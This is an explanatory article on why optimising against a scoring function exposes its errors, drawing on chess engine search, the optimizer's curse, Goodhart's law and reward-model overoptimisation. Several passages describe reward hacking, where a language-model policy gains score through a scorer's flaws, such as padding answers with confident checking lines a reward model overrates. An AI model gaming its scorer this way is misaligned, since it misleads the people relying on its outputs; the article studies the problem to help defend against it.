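# Keeping a scoring function reliable while a search or learner optimises against it

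## Scores, targets and optimisers

A scoring function, or scorer, is any rule, program or trained model that gives a number to a candidate, such as a chess position, an answer to a question or one step in a calculation. A chess engine picks the move that leads to the best-scoring positions, and developers of language models (the programs behind chatbots) use scores to select one answer out of many or to train the model. The score stands in for the target, which is what people care about, such as winning the game or getting the calculation right. This works as long as high-scoring candidates also do well on the target.

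Optimisation weakens the link between score and target, because a search for high scores finds both good candidates and bad ones that the scorer overrates. Chess programmers faced this problem decades before language models, and much of what they learned still applies.

### Why anyone settles for a score

In chess, the target has a definite value, but calculating it takes too long to be useful. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) notes that the game involves no chance or hidden information, so every position is already a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. Nobody has a practical way to find out which. Assuming about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves, Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 possible continuations from the starting position. A machine checking one every microsecond would need more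 than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short calculation on the pile sizes in binary shows who is winning. Chess Programming Wiki's *Evaluation* notes that if chess had such a formula, an engine would only need to look one move ahead.

Shannon's substitute was a rough sum. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point, and each extra legal move adds a tenth. If White is a rook up but has two more isolated pawns than Black and six fewer legal moves, the score is 5 − 1 − 0.6, or 3.4 in White's favour. Chess programmers call this kind of score, computed without looking at further moves, a static evaluation. Shannon acknowledged that the principles behind it have only "a kind of statistical validity" and that counterexamples to any of them probably exist. Many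 engines now use a neural network instead of a hand-written sum. In Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, a score of 1.0 once meant an advantage of one pawn but now means a 50% chance of winning, which ties the scale more directly to the target.

The other running example comes from mathematics. A language model usually solves a problem by writing out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that ends in an answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes an exercise in which the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator. If x is the numerator, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14. Suppose a model fails to double the 7 and writes 5x = 6x − 7. The steps before that line are correct and the later ones follow logically from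 it, but the final answer is 7.

An outcome reward model, which is a learned scorer for finished answers, can at best give the answer 7 a low score. A process reward model, or PRM, scores every step, and a good one would score the early lines high and the faulty line low. Checking steps takes more human work, because a program can compare an answer with an answer key, but a competent person has to read a step to know whether it is sound. However, checking only the answer misses solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and a new problem has no answer key to check against.

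A PRM trained on labelled steps estimates the probability that each step is correct. To compare whole solutions, its users must combine the step scores into one, which is called aggregation. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities; others take the mean, the lowest or the last. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) treats the aggregation rule as part of the scorer under test. This seems right, because changing the rule changes the number that the search maximises even when the step scores stay the same.

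Sometimes nobody can observe the target. For example, there is no final result or correct answer that shows how good a piece of advice is or how helpful a summary is. Developers then show people two responses at a time, ask which is better, and fit a model whose scores predict the choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard version, in which the probability that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. Comparisons therefore determine how much better one response is than another, but leave the zero point of the scale arbitrary. Much of the evidence about optimising learned scores comes from models of this type.

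### Proxy and reference

The proxy score is the score that a search or learner actually maximises. A reference score is a more trusted score, harder to obtain, that experimenters keep out of the optimisation and use to check the proxy. The term is most useful in experiments where the target itself is impractical to measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because asking people about every output would have been too expensive. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels, optimised against only the proxies, and scored the results with both the proxies and the gold model.

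A reference of this kind is still a model and can be wrong about what people want. It is useful because it is independent of the optimisation, though how independent varies between designs. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes a set-up from the AI company Anthropic in which researchers split their preference data in half, trained one scorer on each half, and optimised against only one of them. The other scorer can expose quirks that come from a particular half of the data, but it is poor at exposing mistakes that the human labellers made throughout, because both halves contain them.

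For problems with a checkable answer, the reference can be a verifier, which is a program or model that checks whether an answer or a proof is correct. A chess engine can use the results of complete games, which are an even better reference but slow to obtain.

### Search

Chess engines optimise by looking ahead. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to score. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth the lowest of its three scores. These lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. A deeper search works back from the furthest positions to the present one, taking the highest value where White moves and the lowest where Black does. The search applies the scoring function only to the furthest positions and derives all other values from those scores,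 so the choice of move can depend on the score of a single distant position.

The simplest search with a language model is best-of-n, in which the model writes n complete answers, the scorer rates each one, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The model does not change, and n sets the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the search selects for a high score. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) uses a weighted variant that adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer. If three solutions to the fraction problem end in 14 and score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, while one ends in 7 and scores 0.9, plain best-of-n returns 7 and the weighted variant returns 14.

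Beam search applies the scorer earlier, to unfinished solutions. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) describes a procedure in which the model might write 16 different first steps, and the search keeps the four that the PRM scores highest. The model then writes four continuations of each, giving 16 new candidates, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. This avoids a lot of work on bad beginnings, but it also gives the scorer many more chances to be wrong. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, stress that once the search has dropped the right beginning, it cannot recover it, even if later scores are accurate. (They analyse a version that ranks unfinished answers by the model's own probabilities and uses a reward model only at the end, so not every beam search uses a PRM.) In lookahead search, the model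 writes a few steps beyond the one being judged, and the PRM's score at the end of that continuation decides whether the step is kept.

### Training

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, which in this setting is called a policy (a rule for producing outputs). The policy writes answers, the scorer scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjusted policy then writes new answers. Unlike a search, which starts afresh with each question, training builds on earlier rounds, so after thousands of them the policy may produce text that it would hardly ever have written at the start.

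Any such algorithm needs a baseline score for each question, since 0.6 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs less computation. The policy generates a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in DeepSeekMath's own training, and the group's average score is the baseline. Each answer's reward is its score minus the average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

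If a verifier gives 1 to two correct answers in a group of eight and 0 to the six wrong ones, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the words of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. With a PRM, the algorithm normalises the scores of individual steps, and each word receives the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the answer.

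Because of the division, a group whose scores differ only slightly yields rewards as large as a group whose scores differ widely. This hardly matters with an exact verifier, but a learned scorer's small errors can produce those slight differences.

### How far the model has moved

Researchers need some measure of how much an optimiser has changed the outputs, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. To compute it, one draws outputs from the new policy, asks for each how many times more likely the new policy is to write it than the starting policy was, takes the logarithm, and averages:

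KL(new ‖ start) = average over outputs y from the new policy of log [ p_new(y) / p_start(y) ]

Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the starting model gave a certain answer one time in ten and the trained model always gives it, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. (The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat.)

Best-of-n doesn't change the model, but it changes which outputs reach the user, so KL divergence applies there too. Gao and colleagues calculate it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 0.6 nats for the best of 4, 3.2 for the best of 64 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

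KL divergence is also used to keep the policy close to the starting model. In the usual training objective, which Liu and colleagues write out, the policy maximises its average score minus a constant times its divergence from the starting model, so a departure is worthwhile only if it raises the score enough to offset the penalty. But the measure is crude. A policy's phrasing can change a lot without affecting the score, and Gao and colleagues note that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. They advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across different methods.

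### Accurate on which candidates?

The usual way to test a scorer is to collect some candidates, obtain trusted labels for them, and count how often the scorer agrees with the labels. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the result is the share of held-out pairs in which the response people preferred gets the higher score. This figure is easy to obtain and to compare across models, but it measures agreement only on the collected candidates.

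An optimiser produces outputs that differ from those the scoring function was tested on. For example, a process reward model (PRM) might overrate any solution that ends with several lines of confident double-checking. If the test set contains hardly any such solutions, the PRM can still do very well on it, but a policy trained against the PRM will be rewarded for writing them. Liu and colleagues distinguish between the distribution that the training data came from and the one that the optimised policy generates; good predictions on the first don't guarantee good predictions on the second. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a scorer that is trained on the starting policy's outputs and then applied to a policy that shifts further from them as training goes on. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already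 called for reward models that are accurate on states the agent has never visited.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reward-model error from policy regret. Reward-model error is disagreement with a trusted score on a test set. Policy regret is what a user loses by optimising the proxy. It is measured as the gap in trusted score between the resulting policy and the best policy within the same KL distance, divided by the full range of trusted scores available. Regret matters more because the scorer is used to choose outputs. A scorer can misorder a hundred bad answers without affecting the output if it always ranks a good one first, but a rare error that puts a bad answer first can decide the output every time.

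Regret is harder to measure than test-set accuracy. Somebody has to run the optimisation and then collect trusted judgements of the output. Wen and colleagues point out that when the result is poor, it may be unclear whether the scorer or the training procedure is the cause. Test-set accuracy therefore remains the common measure, and much effort goes into finding a better one that takes less compute than a full training run.

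Specialists explain the underlying fault differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a shift in distribution, in which the policy moves into regions where the scorer had little data. Lambert calls it a problem of measurement rather than generalisation, because the policy does get better at what the scorer rewards, even on the validation set, but the scorer rewards the wrong thing. Fresh labels on the policy's new outputs should help if the scorer only lacked data on them. If the labellers themselves favour long answers, more labels from the same people will teach the scorer the same preference. Real scorers probably have both problems, in proportions that are hard to know beforehand.

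### The order of the work

Developers work on a scorer in a rough sequence, though they often return to earlier steps. They first build it. For a chess engine, this means fitting an evaluation function to the search that will use it; for a process reward model (PRM), it means getting step labels and choosing an aggregation rule. Where the task allows, they can use a program or proof checker to compute the score instead. Before anyone optimises against a learned scorer, testers can look for candidates that fool it, retrain it on what they find, and look again, because fixing one flaw may leave others or create new ones.

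The proxy score normally rises during optimisation, so its rise is weak evidence of progress. Developers need a reference score to check whether the target is rising too. Overoptimisation is when the proxy still rises while the target falls. A frequent cause is reward hacking, which means gaining score through a flaw in the scorer instead of through better work. Developers can limit optimisation by using fewer candidates, stopping earlier or tightening the KL constraint, or they can update the scorer on the policy's current outputs. For some tasks neither is enough, and people have to keep judging the work themselves. How strong these safeguards need to be depends on how easily a search finds the scorer's errors.

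## Why optimising a score finds its errors

Even if a scorer's errors average zero, the candidate with the highest score will tend to be worse than its score indicates. It usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the scorer overrated it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where an organisation estimates the value of each option and chooses the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen option should disappoint on average even if every estimate is unbiased.

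Take three options that are all worth exactly zero, with estimates that err by a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because errors then decide the choice less often. (Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the paper, replaced some simulated figures for this but kept the conclusion.)

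### How much of a high score is real

Let each candidate's score be its value plus an error, with both independent and normally distributed around zero. Among candidates with a given score, the average value is

average value = score × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts value from score. Such a slope equals the covariance of value and score divided by the variance of the score, and the covariance here is simply var(value), because the error is unrelated to the value. With normal distributions the prediction holds at every score, including the highest.

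The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.85. Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of its true value and an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 100 candidates scores about 3.55 on average, and half of that is error.

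| Standard deviation of error | Candidates | Score of the winner | Value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 8.61 | 1.72 |

Candidates chosen with the noisier scorer have higher scores but are worse. Even the best-scoring of 10,000 candidates under the noisier scorer is slightly worse than the best-scoring of 100 under the better one. With either scorer, selecting from more candidates still increases value, because each extra point of score adds a constant fraction of a point in value, but the gap between score and value also grows.

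The usual correction is to shrink each estimate towards the average. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. If all candidates have equally noisy scores, shrinking corrects the expectation without changing the choice, because every score shrinks by the same factor. It can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. For example, if the true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a score of 4 with an error deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.8, while a score of 3 with an error deviation of 0.5 shrinks to 2.4, so the candidate with the lower raw score is the better choice.

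### Rare but enormous errors

Value rises steadily with score in this model because large normal errors are extremely rare. The result is different for a scorer that is exact except for a bug that gives one candidate in a thousand, whatever its quality, a bonus that lifts it above any correct score. A test on random candidates would find this scorer right 99.9% of the time. The bonuses vary so much in size that the candidate with the largest one always wins. If values again have a standard deviation of 1, the top scorer among 10 candidates is worth 1.52 on average, and the top scorer among 100 is worth 2.27. But a set of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing a candidate that triggers the bug, and the winner's average value drops to 1.19. A set of 10,000 nearly always contains one, and the winner is then worth no more on average than a candidate picked at random.

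A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. Suppose a score is the sum of a true value and an error. A score of 6 could then come from a value of 3 and an error of 3, or from a value of 0 and an error of 6. If value and error are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the even split is about 8,000 times more likely, so high scores usually come with high value. If errors are instead heavy-tailed, with a probability density that falls with the fourth power of their size, an error of 3 is only 16 times more likely than an error of 6, while a value of 3 is still 90 times less likely than a value of 0. The single large error is then the more likely explanation, and increasingly so at higher scores.

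*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved the general result for errors that are independent of value. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the values, the average value of candidates above a score threshold returns to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and value has no upper limit, the average value rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal, the highest scores correlate negatively with the goal.

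Penalising KL divergence from the starting model does not always stop a policy from exploiting errors in the score. Suppose the starting model's answers score above any large number t with probability 1/t³. A new policy could raise the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred. This would add about 10 or more to its average score, at a divergence of about 0.15 nats, a quarter of the divergence from picking the highest-scoring of 4 answers. If one answer in 100,000 scored above a million instead, the policy could make the same gain at a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all the policy's answers would be the same as before, so their average quality would hardly change.

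Kwa and colleagues proved that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring random strings and text from a chat model. Most score distributions looked approximately normal, and one was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings found only very improbable ones. A policy that wrote the best of them 1% of the time would diverge by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, but it found no sign of errors large enough to matter in this way.

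Gao and colleagues had found, however, that optimising heavily against learned reward models lowers the reference score. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happens because error and value are not independent.

### Errors that depend on the candidate

If a score's errors are independent of the candidates' value, selecting by that score cannot lower the average value. Making a candidate better without changing its error can only improve its chance of being chosen, so the chosen candidates are on average at least as good as random ones. A policy can therefore end up worse than it began only if the errors are related to value.

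Kwa and colleagues give an example in which such a relation stops the value from rising, even without heavy tails. The scorer is exact on very good and very bad candidates but makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on those in the middle. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but an error of 8 (four standard deviations) is far more common than a true value of 8, so almost all of the highest scores go to mediocre candidates that the scorer overrated.

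A learned scorer's errors depend on the answer being scored, because the scorer is less reliable on answers unlike its training data. An optimiser can keep moving towards the kinds of answers the scorer overrates. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes how a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy can lose that correlation during optimisation, leaving the true reward lower than it was at the start.

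People often discuss these failures as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise.

Regressional Goodhart is the selection effect worked out above. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest recruits will usually be less exceptional in ability than in height.

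In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not outside it. A solution with two lines of checking may well be more reliable than one with none, but a solution with two hundred probably comes from a model stuck in a loop. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

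Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal share a cause but changing the proxy does not change the goal. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Selecting on its score then produces longer answers that are no better. To avoid this, the scorer needs examples in which length varies but the information stays the same.

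Adversarial Goodhart requires a person or system that games the measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings. Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 that their models were too weak to use such strategies, and warned that the curves they measured might not hold for models that could.

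One scorer can have several of these errors at once, and they can be hard to tell apart from the outside. For example, Gao and colleagues expect causal errors to look much like regressional ones in their experiments.

### When can a proxy never mislead?

Skalse and colleagues asked which proxies are safe to maximise regardless of how the optimiser works. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

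Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot only decides which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards just the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never strictly prefers a worse choice. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be safe or unsafe. Giving 1 for every room works if the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but fails if they are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the last room is then worth more than the other two together.

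Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot doesn't act at random. The proxy that leaves out the kitchen shows why. A robot that cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, gets 0.6 on both the proxy and the true score. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time gets 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true score, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens generally. If the optimiser may use any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies with near-best proxy scores does not help. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each situation, so unless the two rankings match, small changes in those frequencies can raise one reward while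 lowering the other. If the optimiser must choose from a finite list of policies, there is always some useful proxy that is unhackable without copying the full ranking.

Language models choose words at random, so the strict result is the relevant one for them. That result alone is a weak reason for alarm, because a single misordered pair makes a proxy hackable even if no training run would come near it. Skalse and colleagues say their definition may be too strict. *Correlated Proxies* uses a more practical definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

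### Deeper search with a faulty evaluation

A chess engine selects on noisy scores repeatedly, because it takes a maximum or a minimum at every level of its search. In an analysis first published in 1980, Beal tried to calculate how much searching improves on the static evaluation, and found that in a simple model it produces a less reliable score.

In the model, every position is either won or lost for the player to move, and the scorer misjudges a small share of positions at random. Suppose there are two moves in each position. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, and the share of lost positions stays the same from level to level if it is 38.2%. Let the scorer misjudge 1% of positions, and look one move ahead:

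- In 38.2% of positions, both moves lose. If the scorer misjudges either of the resulting positions, the player seems to have a win. The error rate is about 2%.
- In 47.2% of positions, exactly one move wins. If the scorer misjudges the position after that move, the win disappears. The error rate is about 1%.
- In the remaining 14.6%, both moves win, and the scorer would have to misjudge both resulting positions. This is rare enough to ignore.

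The average is 0.382 × 2% + 0.472 × 1%, or about 1.24%. Looking ahead one level has increased the error rate by about a quarter. Each further level does the same, so the rate reaches almost 3% after five levels. With 40 moves in each position, a single level multiplies a small error rate by 2.82.

Nau (1980) independently reached a similar result in *Pathology on Game Trees*, which proved that for an infinite class of game trees, searching deeper brings the choice of move ever closer to random, as long as the search does not reach the end of the game. As depth increases, good and bad moves become more likely to receive the same score, in which case the program has to guess between them.

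*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), also by Nau, found the effect in a playable game. Two players take turns cutting a board of random ones and zeros in half and discarding one half, and the last remaining square decides who wins. A natural scoring function counts the ones left on the board. Twelve moves from the end, when one of the two available moves wins and the other loses, a search one move deep picks the winning move 63.3% of the time, but a search five moves deep picks it 60.8% of the time.

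### Why chess programs gain from depth anyway

Chess programs do play better when they search deeper, so the models must have left something out. Beal's later explanation, published in 1982, is that neighbouring positions resemble each other. One move changes only a small part of a chessboard, and a player with an overwhelming advantage usually has several ways to win. If the scorer misjudges the position after one winning move, the search can still find a win through another.

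Beal added this clustering to the model by giving the same result to every position in some sibling groups. Siblings are positions reachable in one move from the same position. With 16 moves per position, search starts to reduce errors once about 30% of the groups are uniform. He then counted uniform groups in the ending of king and pawn against king. With the pawn on the edge of the board, he found 17,773, compared with about 5,000 expected if results were independent. Depending on the pawn's file, the corresponding clustering in the model was between 70% and 80%, which is enough for search to reduce errors with any number of moves per position.

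Nau tested the same idea by filling the board of ones and zeros differently, so that each move changes a position's strength by one unit and sibling positions are similar. Twelve moves from the end, the share of correct choices now rose with search depth, from 87.2% when looking one move ahead to 93.0% when looking five moves ahead.

Another explanation is that the chance of getting the winner wrong varies between positions. In Beal's model, every error turns a win into a loss or the reverse, and errors are equally likely in every position. An engine that misjudges a position by half a pawn may get the winner wrong if the game is level, but is unlikely to if one side is a rook ahead. *Why Minimax Works* (Lustrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) argues that deeper searches evaluate positions where such an error is less likely, and that this alone removes the problem, without any special structure in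 the game. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) reaches the same conclusion with a model in which positions have a range of values instead of two.

The improvement in accuracy has to be large enough to offset the growth in error. In Beal's two-move model, this would require the error rate at the evaluated positions to fall by about a fifth with each extra level of search. Nau's scorer became much more accurate towards the end of the game, but deeper search still led to worse moves.

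In *Search versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko studied a real chess ending, king and rook against king, for which a database gives the exact number of moves to mate in all 28,056 distinct positions. They added random errors to these numbers and ran searches up to 32 half-moves deep. The resulting values were often further from the truth than the corrupted numbers they came from, even though this ending has similar neighbouring positions and many chances to blunder. Judea Pearl had suggested that traps which end the game early make search reliable. Despite the less accurate values, the program's play improved with depth until it levelled off.

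The optimizer's curse accounts for the difference. White wants the shortest mate, so at the lowest level of the search the program picks the smallest of several noisy estimates, which is usually too small. Higher levels choose among estimates that are already too small, and they do not undo the bias. But the bias is about the same for every move, so it hardly affects which move comes out best. Once Sadikov and colleagues subtracted the bias, search did bring moderately corrupted evaluations closer to the truth. A chess engine can tolerate such a shift because it only has to rank moves, but the shift misleads anyone who reads the score as a forecast of the result.

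These explanations are compatible, and their relative importance probably varies between games. Even in chess, looking further ahead sometimes leads to worse decisions. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found such situations in all three games they tested: chess (using two endings), a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order.

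## How chess engines keep their evaluation accurate under deep search

On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second. If its evaluation badly overrated one position in a billion, a search at that speed would come across such a position about every two seconds. Yet the program keeps getting stronger. Version 18 gained up to 46 Elo on version 17, and Stockfish 19, the current version, gained up to 44 more. On the Elo rating scale, a lead of 44 points means an expected score of about 56%, counting a draw as half a win. The developers protect the evaluation through how the program searches and how they train and test it.

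### Evaluating only quiet positions

Suppose material is level and White can start a series of captures on one square. A white bishop takes a knight, a pawn takes the bishop, a rook takes the pawn, and the black queen takes the rook. With Shannon's piece values, the four captures bring White's score to +3, 0, +1 and then −4. A search that stopped after the first capture would put White a knight ahead, and one that stopped after the third would put White a pawn ahead.

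Programmers call this mistake the horizon effect. It also leads programs to give up material needlessly. If a program is bound to lose a bishop within its search depth, it can sacrifice a pawn first to delay that loss until just after the search ends. The line then appears to lose only a pawn. Chess Programming Wiki traces the effect to the depth limit, which makes an inevitable but postponable event look avoidable. Because the search picks the highest score it can find, it favours lines that delay losses past that limit.

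Stockfish deals with this through a quiescence search, which starts where the main search ends. The player to move can either accept the static evaluation, which programmers call standing pat, or make a capture, after which the opponent has the same choice. This goes on until neither side has a capture worth making. In the example, once the rook has taken the pawn, Black can stand pat at +1 or take the rook and bring White's score down to −4, so Black takes it. White therefore stands pat at 0 instead of taking the pawn. One step earlier, Black recaptures the bishop, which leads to 0, rather than leave White a knight ahead, so the bishop's original capture is worth 0.

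Standing pat assumes that the player has some move at least as good as doing nothing. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, this is sound because it usually holds. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every available move makes the position worse, and standing pat makes no sense for a player in check, who has to respond. In its 2025 source code, Stockfish does not stand pat when in check and instead tries the moves that escape it.

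The quiescence search runs at the end of every line, so it takes shortcuts to stay fast. It skips captures that clearly lose material. After the first couple of moves, it mostly considers only checks, promotions and recaptures on the square where the last move landed. It misses slower threats. For example, it treats a position as quiet when a rook has no safe squares but nothing attacks it yet.

Developers also train evaluation networks mainly on quiet positions. The network then learns from the kind of position the engine will use it on, and does not have to learn to foresee captures that a short search can play out.

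### Learning from a slower and stronger engine

Stockfish's evaluation is an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, a design that Yu Nasu introduced in 2018 for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The network is small and runs on an ordinary processor. Its inputs record which piece stands on which square, and one move changes only a few of them. The engine can therefore update the sums in the first layer by subtracting the contribution of the piece's old square and adding that of the new one, instead of recalculating them from scratch.

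Such a network is fast but has limited capacity, so the quality of its training scores matters a lot. Most of these scores come from Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Lc0 has a much larger network, trained on games it played against itself. It examines far fewer positions per second than Stockfish but evaluates each one better. Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) describes how its team thought of training an NNUE network on Lc0 data while looking for an April Fools' joke, then found that the idea was worth taking seriously. McMonigle wrote in *NNUE training set generation* that Lc0 had supplied the scores for most positions used to train Stockfish 14.

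The amount of data has grown since then. For version 18, the developers built an automated training process that can use over 100 billion positions with Lc0 evaluations. For version 19, they used hundreds of billions and rescored them all with one strong Lc0 network. Rescoring probably helps because different networks make different mistakes and may use different scales, so mixing their scores would give similar positions inconsistent values.

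Version 19 also introduced quantisation-aware training. Stockfish's network calculates with rounded integers to save time, and this method imitates the rounding during training so that the network adapts to it. Otherwise the engine would search with a slightly different scorer from the one the developers trained.

A scorer trained to copy a stronger one can inherit its mistakes, and can make new ones where it lacks the capacity to match it. In version 16.1, Stockfish dropped the last of its hand-written evaluation and added a second, smaller network for positions that seemed easily decided, where speed seemed more important than precision. Version 19 removed the small network, which made the engine stronger in positions where that network had performed poorly. Some positions look decided but are not, and a search that passes through millions of lopsided positions will find some that the smaller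 network scores incorrectly.

### Correcting the evaluation during a game

A chess engine can use its search results to check its evaluation. If the static evaluation of a position is 50 internal units but a search several moves deep returns 10, the evaluation was probably too high. It may also be too high for other positions with the same pawn arrangement, since pawns move slowly and shape the rest of the game. Stockfish records these differences in a table called correction history and uses them to adjust later evaluations.

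Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history* reproduces the original change to the code, which took the idea from another engine, Caissa. For each pawn structure and side to move, the table holds a number between −1,024 and 1,024. Stockfish's current code updates it as follows:

new entry = old entry + b − old entry × |b| / 1,024

Here b is the search result minus the static evaluation, multiplied by a factor that grows with search depth. In the 2025 code the factor is depth/8, so a search to depth 16 counts twice as much as one to depth 8. The last term shrinks the old entry a little at each update, which keeps the entry within its limits and gradually reduces the influence of old evidence.

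In the example, a search to depth 8 gives b = −40, which changes an empty entry to −40. A second result of the same size lowers it to about −78. (This calculation omits the constant for each table by which the present code also multiplies b.) The original version divided the entry by 32 before applying it, so after the second update the next position with these pawns would score about 2.4 units lower.

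The original version limited the total adjustment to 32 units and a single update to half the entry's maximum. Stockfish displays a score as +1 when it means a 50% chance of winning, which is 356 units in the 2025 code's rough model of winning chances. On that scale, the original correction would change a displayed score by less than a tenth of a point.

Stockfish has to be selective about which search results it uses to correct its evaluation. To save time, it stops searching a position once it has shown that the score is at least, or at most, some value. If the static evaluation is 50 and the search stops after showing that the score is at least 30, 50 may still be right, so the code makes no update. If the search shows that the score is at least 80, the evaluation was too low, so the code raises the entry. The code also ignores results where the best move is a capture, presumably because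 they reflect the tactics of one position more than its pawn structure.

Later changes made the correction broader and larger:

- In September 2024, developers added tables for the placement of other pieces, which they adapted from the engines Sirius and Starzix. They tuned the weights of all the tables by playing 75,000 games, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240917-1901* (2024) records.
- In January 2025, they began using the size of the correction as a measure of uncertainty. Stockfish often stops examining a position whose static evaluation is so good that the opponent would avoid it. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346* (2025), the required margin now depends on the correction, so the engine is more careful where its evaluation has recently been wrong.
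- Later that month, they removed the table for major pieces (queens and rooks) and slightly increased the other weights, a change listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250126-2141* (2025).
- In December 2025, they let parallel search threads share their corrections, so that one thread can benefit from positions another has searched. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042* (2025) again credits Caissa with doing this first.

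With the weights in the 2025 code, all the tables at their limits would together shift an evaluation by about 312 units, almost ten times the original maximum. The code keeps corrected evaluations outside the range reserved for proven wins and losses, so the search can always distinguish an estimate from a proven result.

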